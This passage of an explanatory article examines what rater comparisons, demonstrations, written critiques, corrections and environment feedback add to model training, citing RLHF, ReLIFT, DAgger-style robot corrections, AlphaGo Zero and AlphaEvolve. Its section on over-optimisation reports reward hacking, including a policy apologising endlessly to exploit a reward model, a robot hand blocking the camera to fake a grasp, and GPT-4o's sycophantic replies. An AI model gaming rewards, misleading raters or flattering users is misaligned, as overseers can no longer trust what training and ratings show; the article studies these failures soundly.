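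The feedback that taught Hopper to backflip very probably extended what it could do, but nobody measured this the way later studies of language models did. Christiano and colleagues didn't count how often an untrained Hopper flips over and lands upright. They also gave the feedback themselves and judged the result from videos.

### Why language models explore less

Hopper takes three motor commands at a time, and almost any commands move it somehow, so a rater can usually find some difference between two clips. A language model with random weights, by contrast, would produce meaningless strings of tokens, and a rater would have no reason to prefer one to another. RLHF therefore starts from a model that can already write.

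That head start makes the judgements useful, but it also limits what people can judge. The model mostly samples answers to which it already gives high probability, and the usual KL penalty discourages it from moving far from them. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. After reinforcement learning, the model failed every attempt on more of the AIME problems than the fine-tuned model, and its choice of tokens was more constrained. The paper attributes this to training only on the model's own samples. The rewards came from automatic checks, but human raters face the same difficulty because they can only choose among the answers the model produces.

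*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) encourages language models to explore by adding a novelty bonus to the usual reward, which makes their outputs more varied. But these outputs may still all be ones the model had a non-negligible chance of producing before this training.

### What repeated rounds can do

Training a model on a rater's choices changes its next batch of attempts, so many rounds of selection can produce behaviour absent from the first batch.

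Suppose the amount a robot rotates backwards in each attempt follows a bell curve with an average of zero degrees and a standard deviation of 10 degrees. A full flip is 36 standard deviations away, so the first batch of attempts will never contain one. In each round, a rater picks the better half of the attempts, and training moves the robot's average to the average of that half, which is about 8 degrees higher. If the spread stays the same, the average will reach 360 degrees after about 45 rounds, even though the rater only chose between attempts the robot had already made.

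If the robot's attempts instead become as uniform as the half that the rater chose, their spread shrinks by about 40% each round, and the average never gets much past 20 degrees. Repeated judgement can move an agent far from its initial behaviour only if something keeps producing new variation. In the robot experiments, the researchers added a bonus for varied actions to encourage exploration.

Further training usually reduces the variety of a language model's answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured this variety on 15 tasks. On average, it was highest in base models, lower in models trained only with rewards, and lowest in fully trained models. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while those rewarded for correct code kept 88%. The fully trained models wrote better answers on the tasks where another model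 judged quality, so the loss of variety matters most to developers who want to keep improving a model through further rounds of training.

Fresh judgements also keep the reward model accurate. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting comparisons only at the beginning of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to extremely long rallies. DeepMind explains that the agent kept exploring after the feedback stopped and reached situations that nobody had judged, where the reward model's scores were unreliable.

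Developers of language models can repeat the cycle too, but early systems did so only to a limited extent. The best-known early example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that can alternate indefinitely between collecting comparisons and training the model. In practice, most of the comparisons were between answers from models trained only on demonstrations, so InstructGPT provides little evidence of what many rounds of judgement could achieve.

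### Requests that raters never judged

Even a single round can affect answers to requests that no rater has seen, because the reward model scores new answers by itself. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 people to write demonstrations and rank answers. To test whether the reward model had learned only these people's tastes, they split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by people outside the training groups and 72.4% of those made by people inside them.

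InstructGPT also answered questions about computer code and followed instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. The evidence is a few examples with hand-picked prompts, and the model often replied in English to requests in other languages. GPT-3, its base model, could already do these tasks with careful prompting, and it answered the example question about code in roughly half of its attempts. Human feedback therefore made existing abilities easier to use.

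Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues tested generalisation more systematically in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, then tested it on news articles. They also gave instruction-following models new kinds of request, including some with several steps. GPT-4 judged the answers in place of people. Models trained with RLHF generalised better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, especially when the test inputs differed more from the training data, but gave much less varied answers to the same input.

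This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human judgement, because the RLHF models started from the fine-tuned ones and then received extra data. Better demonstrations might close the gap. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning could match or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks when the training data had varied prompts and worked reasoning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) supports this with a proof that, in a simplified setting, fine-tuned models do well on new problems if the methods needed to solve them were common enough in training.

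Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove an upper bound on RLHF's generalisation error that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the amount of training data. Four times as much data halves the bound. Their proof assumes a simple linear reward model and data that covers the relevant features well, so it offers little reassurance about requests unlike anything in the data.

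### From conversation to mathematics

Studies of generalisation often change both the prompts and the kind of reward, so it is hard to tell which one mattered. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied them separately. In each run, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm and no KL penalty. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many academic subjects, or open-ended conversation. The reward came from either a check of the final answer or a reward model that scored the whole response without seeing a correct answer.

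These are some of the results, as percentages. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often another language model prefers the answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, with an adjustment for length:

| Training | MATH500 | AIME, 2024 to 2026 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics prompts, answer check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
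| Mathematics prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Conversation prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Fine-tuning on 5,000 conversations | 46.2 | 2.2 | 64.6 | 2.6 |

Training on the conversation prompts with a reward model improved MATH500 scores almost as much as training on competition problems with an answer check, even though only 4.4% of the conversation prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Training with answer checks also improved conversation, but far less than training with the reward model did. Fine-tuning on example conversations made the model much worse at mathematics, though those conversations came from a different collection.

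Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may recognise correct reasoning. Its developers started from Llama 3.1 8B, which had already learned a lot of mathematics, and trained it on a large set of preferences. The reward may therefore reflect more than human opinions about conversation.

Most of the improvement looks like reweighting. Training on 1,000 conversation prompts raised the HumanEval score to 83.5%, slightly higher than training on 5,000 did. With 32 attempts at each of the 90 AIME problems, the base model solved 30, the conversation-trained model 33 and the model trained on mathematics with answer checks 35. On the 2026 exam alone, the base model did best, solving 11 of 30 problems against 8 and 9 for the trained models. These small differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that the trained models could solve many problems the base model couldn't.

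Some of the gain in programming probably comes from learning how to present an answer. The base version of the larger Qwen3-8B scored 32.9% on HumanEval, well below the smaller model, and rose to 90.2% after training on conversation. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, improved only from 54.9% to 56.7%. Presentation explains less of the gain in mathematics. On MATH500, wrong answers due to faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 20.0% of all problems, although this count includes answers that repeated text endlessly.

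### When the score and the opinion part ways

A reward model learns from answers that people judged, but training then changes which answers the policy (the model being trained) gives. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a form of distribution shift. If the policy finds a style, length or loophole that was rare in the judged answers, the reward model has to extrapolate, and training favours whatever the reward model overrates.

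Even a rare mistake can become common in this way. Suppose one clip in 10,000 contains a trick that the reward model overrates by one point. People see 1,800 clips in 900 comparisons, so the chance that none contains the trick is 84%. If all other clips score equally, the trick's share could still rise to 69% under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, as the rare rewarded answer's did in the earlier example.

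Researchers call the general problem over-optimisation. The policy's score under the reward model, called the proxy reward, keeps rising while the quality people care about falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. In over-optimisation, the policy does get better at earning the reward, but the reward no longer measures the quality people care about.

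*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the standard experiment, by Leo Gao and colleagues in 2023. They measured "true" quality with a second, fixed reward model that stood in for human raters. As the policy moved away from its starting point, this score at first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, then declined. Because the scores came from a model, the curve doesn't directly show when human ratings would have started to fall.

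More recent experiments show similar patterns. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rewards based on a list of criteria and tested the model on unfamiliar medical questions. The proxy and the independent score rose together until about step 240, when the independent score peaked at 31.2%. The proxy kept rising to 72%, but the independent score had fallen by step 600. On science questions, the independent score fell 22 points from its peak. *Better Call Reward* (2026) found no real improvement in a test of legal reasoning. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, and the answers grew by an average of 87 words.

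A policy can exploit a reward model with quite simple behaviour. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy apologised repeatedly until training collapsed.

An overall success rate can hide the problem. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies on a learned visual reward and checked the results against the simulator's own records. The robots completed their task more often, but one kind of failure also became more common.

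*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls over-optimisation unavoidable when the reward is a learned model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows with a simple example that this is too strong as a general rule. If a reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, its rankings are still correct, so picking the highest-scoring answer does no harm. Harm depends on whether the errors favour particular answers that training can make more common. When there are many possible answers, some errors probably will favour such answers.

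Developers can collect new comparisons from the current policy and retrain the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains with each round.

Over-optimisation can also take an agent beyond the behaviour that people judged without teaching it anything useful. For example, nobody demonstrated or wanted the endless Pong rallies. The examples from language models are less striking, because longer answers and repeated apologies exaggerate things the models could already do.

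### What raters can see and recognise

Fresh comparisons don't help if the raters prefer the wrong answer. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. When a user said they felt like a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that preference data can encourage such replies by giving too much weight to supportive or confident answers. A reward model that predicted those preferences perfectly would have the same fault.

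Sometimes raters can't see what they need to judge. In OpenAI's experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. The original reward for the robot tasks also penalised using too much force at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because force isn't visible in a video, so raters could not have taught the robots to use less force.

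At other times raters see everything but can't judge it. An agent trained on human comparisons failed to get past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Similarly, raters who can't check a written argument may reward caution or confidence instead of correctness. InstructGPT gave long, hedging replies to simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility.

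People can recognise a backflip without being able to do one, so comparisons could teach Hopper something its trainers could not demonstrate. But recognising a good answer to a difficult proof problem can be almost as hard as writing one. If raters pick the better of two proofs 60% of the time, and their mistakes are random, each comparison carries about 0.03 bits, so they need roughly 34 times as many comparisons as a perfect rater to supply the same information. If they consistently prefer a persuasive wrong proof to an awkward correct one, more comparisons will only reinforce that error in the reward model. And a rater who spots the faulty step in both proofs can't point it out by choosing between them.

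## What do demonstrations, corrections and written comments add?

A person who can write to the model, and not just choose between its answers, can mark the faulty step in a proof, replace it, or write out a correct proof. Each of these gives the model material that it did not produce. Training with a reward has to wait until one of the model's own attempts succeeds, but fine-tuning on a demonstration can start straight away. For a solution made up of the tokens s₁ to sₙ, fine-tuning reduces

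loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(sᵢ | question, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁),

which is the model's average surprise at each token, given the question and the tokens before it.

Suppose a solution has 100 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of one half. It would write the whole solution about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so a reward for that exact text would practically never arrive. Training on a demonstration of the solution still provides an error signal for every token. If this training raises each probability to 99%, the model writes the solution in 37% of its attempts.

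Memorising one solution extends a model's abilities only very narrowly, so researchers test whether demonstrations also help with other problems. In Qu's experiment, 300 worked combinations of F and G raised the share of other problems Qwen3 solved from zero to 75%. Written comments help less directly, because the model still has to turn them into an answer.

### Worked solutions from a stronger model

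Yue and colleagues, who found that base models usually overtake their reward-trained versions, also tested a distilled model. DeepSeek made it by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions written by its much larger model, R1. The distilled model's pass@k stayed well above the base model's at every number of attempts shown.

This is good evidence that demonstrations can help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. It also fits the steering experiments described earlier, which recovered most of the gain from reward training but little of the gain from distillation.

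However, the teacher was a model, so the result doesn't show how much a student would learn from solutions written by people. People often leave out steps that seem obvious to them but that a small model may need. The comparison also shows only that abilities can pass from one model to another. DeepSeek had trained R1 largely with rewards, and testing the student can't show whether those rewards gave R1 new abilities or brought out old ones.

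### Demonstrations only where rewards fail

If demonstrations help most when a model has no successes to learn from, a teacher could save them for those cases. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, began by testing whether they do. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards and another on worked solutions, then tested both on 1,000 questions, sorted by how often the original model had answered them correctly in eight attempts. The copy trained with rewards did better on questions the original had answered correctly at least three times, while the copy trained on worked solutions did better on those the original had always missed.

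They then combined the two in a method called ReLIFT:

1. The model attempts each question several times and learns from rewards using GRPO.
2. If every attempt at a question fails, the program takes a worked solution from DeepSeek-R1 and keeps it if its final answer is correct.
3. Once enough of these solutions have accumulated, the model does one step of supervised fine-tuning on them.
4. Reward training resumes. As the model improves, fewer questions defeat it, so it needs fewer solutions.

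The table gives average results on five mathematics tests and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worked solutions | Average answer length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 0 | 1,542 |
| Rewards only | 46.9% | 0 | 2,175 |
| Worked solutions only | 49.0% | about 46,000 | 5,533 |
| Worked solutions, then rewards | 50.8% | 8,640 | 4,534 |
| ReLIFT | 52.6% | 8,640 | 3,502 |

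The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both methods used the same number of solutions. Giving solutions only for questions the model was failing added 1.8 points. When Ma and colleagues gave solutions to easier questions instead, accuracy fell and answers became longer. Training collapsed when they fine-tuned the model after every reward step on the same questions.

These results don't prove that the model learned to solve problems outside its effective support. A model that fails a problem eight times could still have a success rate of up to about 31% on it, as an earlier section explained, and the reported scores are average success rates, which can rise through reweighting alone. The benefit also varied between models. With Qwen2.5-7B, ReLIFT scored only one point higher than training on worked solutions alone. With Llama 3.1 8B, ReLIFT beat both simpler methods but scored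 17.3%, below the 20.5% of Meta's own instruction-tuned version.

Ma and colleagues say that human experts could write the solutions, but they did not test this. They collected all the solutions from R1 in advance and accept that the method, as tested, is a form of distillation.

### Learning from written comments

A teacher can comment on an attempt without writing a whole solution. But a user usually wants a good answer the first time, before anyone has commented. Song and colleagues therefore looked for ways to train a model on comments so that it would later do better without them.

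The comments in their experiments came from a model, Qwen3-235B, rather than people. The learner was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has about a thirtieth as many parameters. It attempted a problem, and the larger model wrote a critique of up to 200 words that ended by stating whether the answer was correct. If the answer was wrong, the learner tried again with the problem, its first attempt and the critique in its prompt.

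The first training method, self-distillation, teaches the learner to produce its improved answer from the original question alone. Each revised answer gets the weight

A = (reward for the revised answer) − (average reward for the first attempts).

How much the learner gains from revisions depends on which average reward is subtracted. Suppose a quarter of the first attempts are right and all the revisions are right. Subtracting the revisions' average, as GRPO normally would, gives every revision a weight of zero, so the learner gains nothing from them. Subtracting the first attempts' average gives each revision a weight of 0.75, and this method did better in the tests.

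The second method trains the learner to predict the critique of its own attempt, alongside ordinary reward training. A failed attempt earns no reward, but its critique still provides an error signal for every word. Song and colleagues argue that this can change internal features that rewards barely affect when successes are rare. Their proof covers a simplified network learning from a fixed set of attempts and doesn't show that the changed features lead to better answers.

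These are the results for first attempts, made without any comment. The learner trained on each kind of puzzle separately, on a collection called DeepMath for the two mathematics tests, and on story prompts for the writing test. The scores are percentages, except for story writing, which another model scored out of 10:

| Task | Before training | Rewards only | Rewards, with comments in the prompt | Self-distillation | Predicting comments |
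|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out who is lying | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Distances in a grid of 0s and 1s | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest path through a grid | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME24 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Story writing | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Both methods beat reward training on every task, by a wide margin on the puzzles and a much smaller one on mathematics. The middle column of rewards comes from a model that could revise its answers using comments but was not specially trained to answer without them. This model did no better than one trained on rewards alone on two of the puzzles, but it achieved nearly all of the improvement on the distance puzzle, so a model can sometimes learn from comments without either special method.

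Self-distillation worked less well when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the comments mattered. But some critiques gave away the answer, which made them close to demonstrations. In one published example, the learner answered that there was no path through a grid, and the critique listed the squares of a valid path from start to finish. In another, the critique corrected a faulty addition and gave the total, which was the answer to the problem.

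In a third example, the learner had assumed that one islander was honest because he vouched for another, and the critique pointed out that this was circular. The revised answer named the right people as liars, but the learner hadn't worked through any cases. With five islanders there are only 32 possible answers, so this could have been a lucky guess. Because self-distillation rewards the final answer, it would also reinforce the unsupported reasoning.

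Song and colleagues don't report how many problems the original learner could have solved with hundreds of attempts, so their experiment can't show whether comments extended what the learner could do or only reweighted it. It does show that comments can make reward training far more productive. It is still uncertain how well this would work with comments from people, and Song and colleagues expect real feedback to be noisier and to need filtering.

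### Labels for a few chosen pictures

People can also help by labelling examples, if a program can find the ones worth asking about. Bai and colleagues, whose distinction between known classes in a new form and entirely new classes appeared earlier, designed such a method for image classifiers. The program starts with a classifier trained on ordinary labelled pictures and a large set of unlabelled ones. For each unlabelled picture, it calculates the gradient *g*, the change that training on the picture would make to the classifier's weights if the classifier's own guess were right. It then subtracts the average gradient of the ordinary pictures, ḡ, and computes

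score = ((g − ḡ) · v)²,

where *v* is the direction in which the unlabelled pictures' gradients differ most from that average. A high score suggests an unusual picture. An annotator looks at the highest-scoring ones and either picks one of the known classes or marks the picture as belonging to none of them. The first kind of label trains the classifier, and the second trains a detector for unfamiliar things.

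In the main experiments, half of the unlabelled pictures showed known classes with added visual noise, 40% were ordinary, and 10% showed something new, such as house numbers or textures. The table gives the results with textures. The last column is the share of textures that the detector accepted as familiar when it was set to accept 95% of ordinary pictures:

| Labelled pictures | Noisy pictures classified correctly | Textures accepted as familiar |
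|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 52.8% |
| 100 | 86.6% | 22.2% |
| 500 | 90.0% | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.3% | 4.9% |
| 2,000 | 91.1% | 3.6% |

Most of the improvement came with the first hundred labels, though the labels don't account for all of it. An earlier method that used the unlabelled pictures without any new labels already classified 85.6% of the noisy ones correctly, but it was much worse at rejecting textures, accepting 37.2% of them. Choosing the pictures carefully also mattered more for rejecting textures than for classifying noisy pictures. With 1,000 labels on randomly chosen pictures, accuracy on noisy pictures was 89.2%, only about a point lower than with carefully chosen ones, but the detector accepted 9.5% of textures, almost twice as many.

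The two columns measure different kinds of learning. A classifier that knows what a cat looks like can learn from a few labels to recognise one through visual noise. It can also learn from a "none of these" label to reject a texture, but not what the texture is. The detector's test textures came from the same collection as its training examples, so it may do worse on other kinds of unfamiliar input.

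The method is meant for human feedback on real-world data, but this experiment only simulated that. The images came from standard research datasets that already have labels, and Bai and colleagues do not describe recruiting any annotators. Their results show what a small number of correct labels can do, but real annotators would sometimes make mistakes.

### Corrections where the learner goes wrong

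Choosing what to teach is harder when a model acts over many steps, because its mistakes determine what it sees next. A robot trained on an expert's recordings has seen only the situations the expert got into. After one clumsy movement, it may face a situation that isn't in the recordings and make a worse mistake.

Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a 100-step task. It spends an average of one step off course if it recovers immediately from each mistake, and about 37 if it never recovers from the first. More recordings of perfect performances may not help much, since they contain no examples of recovery.

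In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a solution called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner acts, and an expert says what it should have done in the situations it reached. The learner then trains on these corrections together with all the earlier data, and acts again. In later versions for robots, the expert takes over when something goes wrong. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes this for a robot that folds clothes. An operator watches, takes control if the robot gets into trouble, brings it back to a workable position and hands control back. The robot learns from the actions recorded during the takeover.

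*DreamVLA* (2026) has the clearest test of whether it matters where the corrections come from. In simulation, a robot learned four tasks from 800 recordings of an expert. In one version, all the recordings showed the expert working alone. In the other, 600 of them came from three rounds in which the expert helped the robot recover from its own failures. The expert appears to have been another trained controller and not a person. These are the success rates over 100 trials:

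| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 expert recordings | 0% | 51% | 59% | 0% |
| 800 expert recordings | 0% | 54% | 57% | 0% |
| 200 expert recordings, plus 600 with recoveries | 54% | 60% | 69% | 18% |

Using four times as many expert recordings made almost no difference, but adding examples of recoveries raised the robot's observed success rate from 0% to 54% on one task and 18% on another. Even after 100 failures, the original success rate on each task could still have been as high as 3%, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the recoveries extended what the robot could do.

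Human takeovers have produced similar gains on real robots. In *Recova* (2026), they raised average success from 23.8% to 77.5%. While one robot learned to draw a mahjong tile, a person had to take over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and none of seven in the fourth. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) measured how much of a task a robot completed when folding a box or hanging up a jacket. The average rose from 6.8% to 50.7% after one round of corrections and to 79.8% after a second. Each round got the robot to a later stage of the task, where it made new mistakes for people to correct, so a single batch of corrections at the start could not have covered those later stages.

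Some of these gains don't require new abilities. *FlowDAgger* (2026) tested eight real-robot tasks, with 5 to 20 episodes of human correction for each. Average success rose from 48% to 77%, compared with 65% for ordinary fine-tuning. On the toolbox-packing task, ten corrected episodes raised success from 13% to 80%. The method froze the original model's weights and adapted only the internal variables from which it generates movements, so the original model could probably already make most of the necessary movements, and the corrections taught the robot when to make them.

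### Guidance that ends with the prompt

A model can also use help without learning anything from it. Before any training, the Llama model in the experiments by Song and colleagues solved 37.6% of MATH500 problems alone and 58.3% after seeing a critique and trying again. Its weights were the same in both cases, so without the critiques it would again solve 37.6%. Some of the gain may have come from critiques that stated the answer.

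Guidance only helps a model that can act on it. On the puzzle about liars, critiques raised the untrained model's score from 5.8% to 11.9%. On the two grid puzzles, critiques made no difference until the model had trained with them, after which they became very useful.

Training a model to use comments doesn't necessarily teach it to manage without them. Reward training with comments in the prompt made the model much better at following advice, and it solved 63.6% of the puzzles about liars when it could revise its answer. At the first attempt it solved only 35.2%, no better than the 37.3% it solved after training with rewards alone.

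Song and colleagues also tried Feedback Descent, which improves a model's written instructions without changing the model. Better instructions raised the story-writing score from 4.20 to 8.25, more than reward training did, but barely changed the puzzle scores. The model could probably already write better stories but needed instructions that described the judge's criteria. Instructions that applied to every puzzle could not replace help with a particular one.

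The same distinction applies to robots. In *RoboPrompt* (2026), a robot depended on occasional guidance from a person to get through tasks in an unfamiliar layout. The researchers then trained it on the successful guided runs, and over several rounds it succeeded more often with about the same amount of guidance or less.

### Forgetting, imitation and expert time

Fine-tuning on demonstrations can make a model worse at tasks it already does well. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, the model trained on worked solutions got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly before, while the reward-trained model generally kept or improved its accuracy. Demonstrations containing facts new to the model can also make it hallucinate about facts it already knew, as an earlier section described.

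A learner may also copy a teacher's style without gaining anything from it. After training on R1's long solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used an average of 3,503 tokens per MATH500 problem and got 84.8% right, while the reward-trained version used 1,277 tokens and got 85.7% right. The model trained on R1's solutions had learned to write at length whether or not the problem required it. It did score higher on the harder AIME problems, where the long answers were useful.

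Human corrections contain accidental details too. Someone correcting a robot's grip may always lower the hand to the same height but turn the wrist differently each time. *BEE* (2026) uses this variation to set how closely a robot must follow the human's action. The robot stays close to it where corrections are consistent and has more freedom where they vary, with rewards guiding what it does within that freedom. Across three real tasks and one simulated task, the robots averaged a success rate of 91.2%, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other reinforcement learning methods with the same amount of robot practice.

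Expert time is often the main expense, though corrections can keep it down. In one 14-minute session in *Recova*, four robot stations ran at once and people controlled them for 11% of the total station time, or about six minutes. Without a model as teacher, ReLIFT would need people to write thousands of full mathematical solutions, which would take far longer. Comments are quicker to write than solutions, but someone still has to find the mistake.

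The teacher also needs knowledge that the learner lacks. DeepSeek-R1 could supply solutions for ReLIFT because it could already solve many of the problems, and the program had the correct answers, so it could discard DeepSeek-R1's mistakes. For a problem that nobody has solved, there may be no one who can write a demonstration or tell whether a comment is right.

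## What does contact with an environment add?

An environment can give feedback on a problem that nobody has solved. An environment is anything an agent can act on and observe, such as a game, a laboratory or a computer that runs its programs. For example, a developer can time a new program to find out how fast it runs, without anyone knowing the result in advance. A human rater, by contrast, can only pass on what they already know or can recognise.

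Environments can also give far more feedback than people can. The 900 or so comparisons used to train Hopper to do backflips took just under an hour. At that pace, one person would need nearly three years of full-time work to make 4.9 million judgements. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in three days, with the winner of each determined by the rules.

### Learning Go without human games

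The original AlphaGo learned from records of human games before it practised against itself. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues described in October 2017, used no human games. Its network began by choosing moves at random. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee.

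For each position, the network gives every legal move a probability p and estimates the result as a value v between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). The program then runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue and uses them to work out better move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the actual result z is 1 or −1. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training reduces

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p,

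where the sum runs over the legal moves. The first term trains the network to predict results. The second trains it to pick immediately the moves that it could previously find only by searching. The next search starts from these better guesses, so it finds better moves still.

AlphaGo Zero was much stronger with search than without it. Its strongest version had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the same version's network had a rating of 3,055 without search. By the Elo formula, a player that far behind would win about one game in 210,000.

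Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network on expert human games. It predicted human moves better than the self-play network, but the self-play network overtook it in playing strength within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard opening sequences and later shifted toward some that human players had not used. In December 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and the Japanese game shogi. Against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Critics objected to Stockfish's settings, but AlphaZero also won a later 1,000-game match, with 155 wins and six losses.

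This is a clear case of extension by the definition used so far, because a player that moves at random would practically never beat a professional. But it depended on conditions that few other tasks meet. The rules of Go are exact, so the program could simulate any continuation and determine the winner with certainty, and each trial took little computing time.

Self-play also solved the problem of rare successes. Even a random player wins about half its games against another random player, so AlphaGo Zero got nearly one bit of information from each result from the start. Its opponent improved as it did. A language model trying to prove a hard theorem has no opponent at its own level and may fail every time.

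### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues asked whether AlphaZero had learned ideas about chess that human experts lacked but could understand. They looked for directions in its internal activations that corresponded to its choice of one plan over another. They kept the directions that helped a weaker version of the network learn to choose the same moves and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

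Four leading grandmasters then solved positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions of the same kinds. All four did better on the new positions. But four people are too few to rule out chance, and practice with this kind of puzzle may also have helped.

AlphaZero also shows that learning from outcomes can create new representations, at least in a network that starts with none. Its network began with random weights and never saw a human game, so every chess concept in it must have formed while it trained on the results of games and its own searches. The studies of language models' internals, by contrast, found few new features after reward training.

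### A loop of proposals and tests

A language model can propose solutions to many more kinds of problem than AlphaZero, as long as something else can test them. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system at Google DeepMind that improves computer programs in a loop:

1. A person writes a simple starting program and a function that scores programs.
2. The system takes some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt, together with their scores.
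3. Google's Gemini models propose changes to one of the programs.
4. A computer runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score, and the loop repeats.

One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to find a faster way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers). The usual method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve developed a search program that found a method with 48, which works for complex numbers as well as ordinary ones. The percentage reduction grows with size, because a large matrix can be treated as a 4×4 grid of smaller matrices, which can be multiplied by the same method. For matrices with about a million rows, applying the method in ten such rounds would take 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

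*Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) builds on the result with a version that works in any number system that allows division by two. The paper contains no claim that the method runs faster on real computers, since additions and other operations also take time.

AlphaEvolve kept the Gemini models' weights fixed and put better and better programs in their prompts. When Novikov and colleagues kept giving the models the same starting program instead, the results were worse on both tasks they tested. A model can therefore help reach a result far beyond its first attempts without further training, if the rest of the system keeps what worked.

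Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, also trained the model. Their method, TTT-Discover, ran for 50 rounds on each problem. In each round, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b made 512 attempts in eight groups of 64. Each group started from an earlier solution. The system favoured solutions that scored well, had led to good results or had rarely been used as a starting point.

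After each round, the system trained the model on these attempts. It needed only one excellent solution, so it gave an attempt with score R the weight

w = exp(bR) / (average of exp(bR) over the group),

where a larger b favours the best attempts more strongly. Apart from a penalty for moving away from the original model, training makes answers with a weight above 1 more likely and the others less likely. Suppose three attempts score 0, 1.0 and 1.1, and b is 50. Ordinary reward training would compare them with their average of 0.7 and encourage the second and third almost equally. The weights here are about 0, 0.02 and 2.98, so training encourages only the third.

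To see what the loop added, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also took the best of 25,600 separate attempts by the original model, the same total number:

| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | Best of 25,600 separate attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
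| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Program for an H100 chip (microseconds) | 1,371 | None | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Same task on an A100 chip (microseconds) | 4,531 | None | 9,220 | 2,198 |

The clearest evidence for the feedback loop is the chip program, which carries out an operation used in AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. On the H100, TTT-Discover's program was 15% faster than the best human program, while the best separate attempt took almost four times as long to run as the human one.

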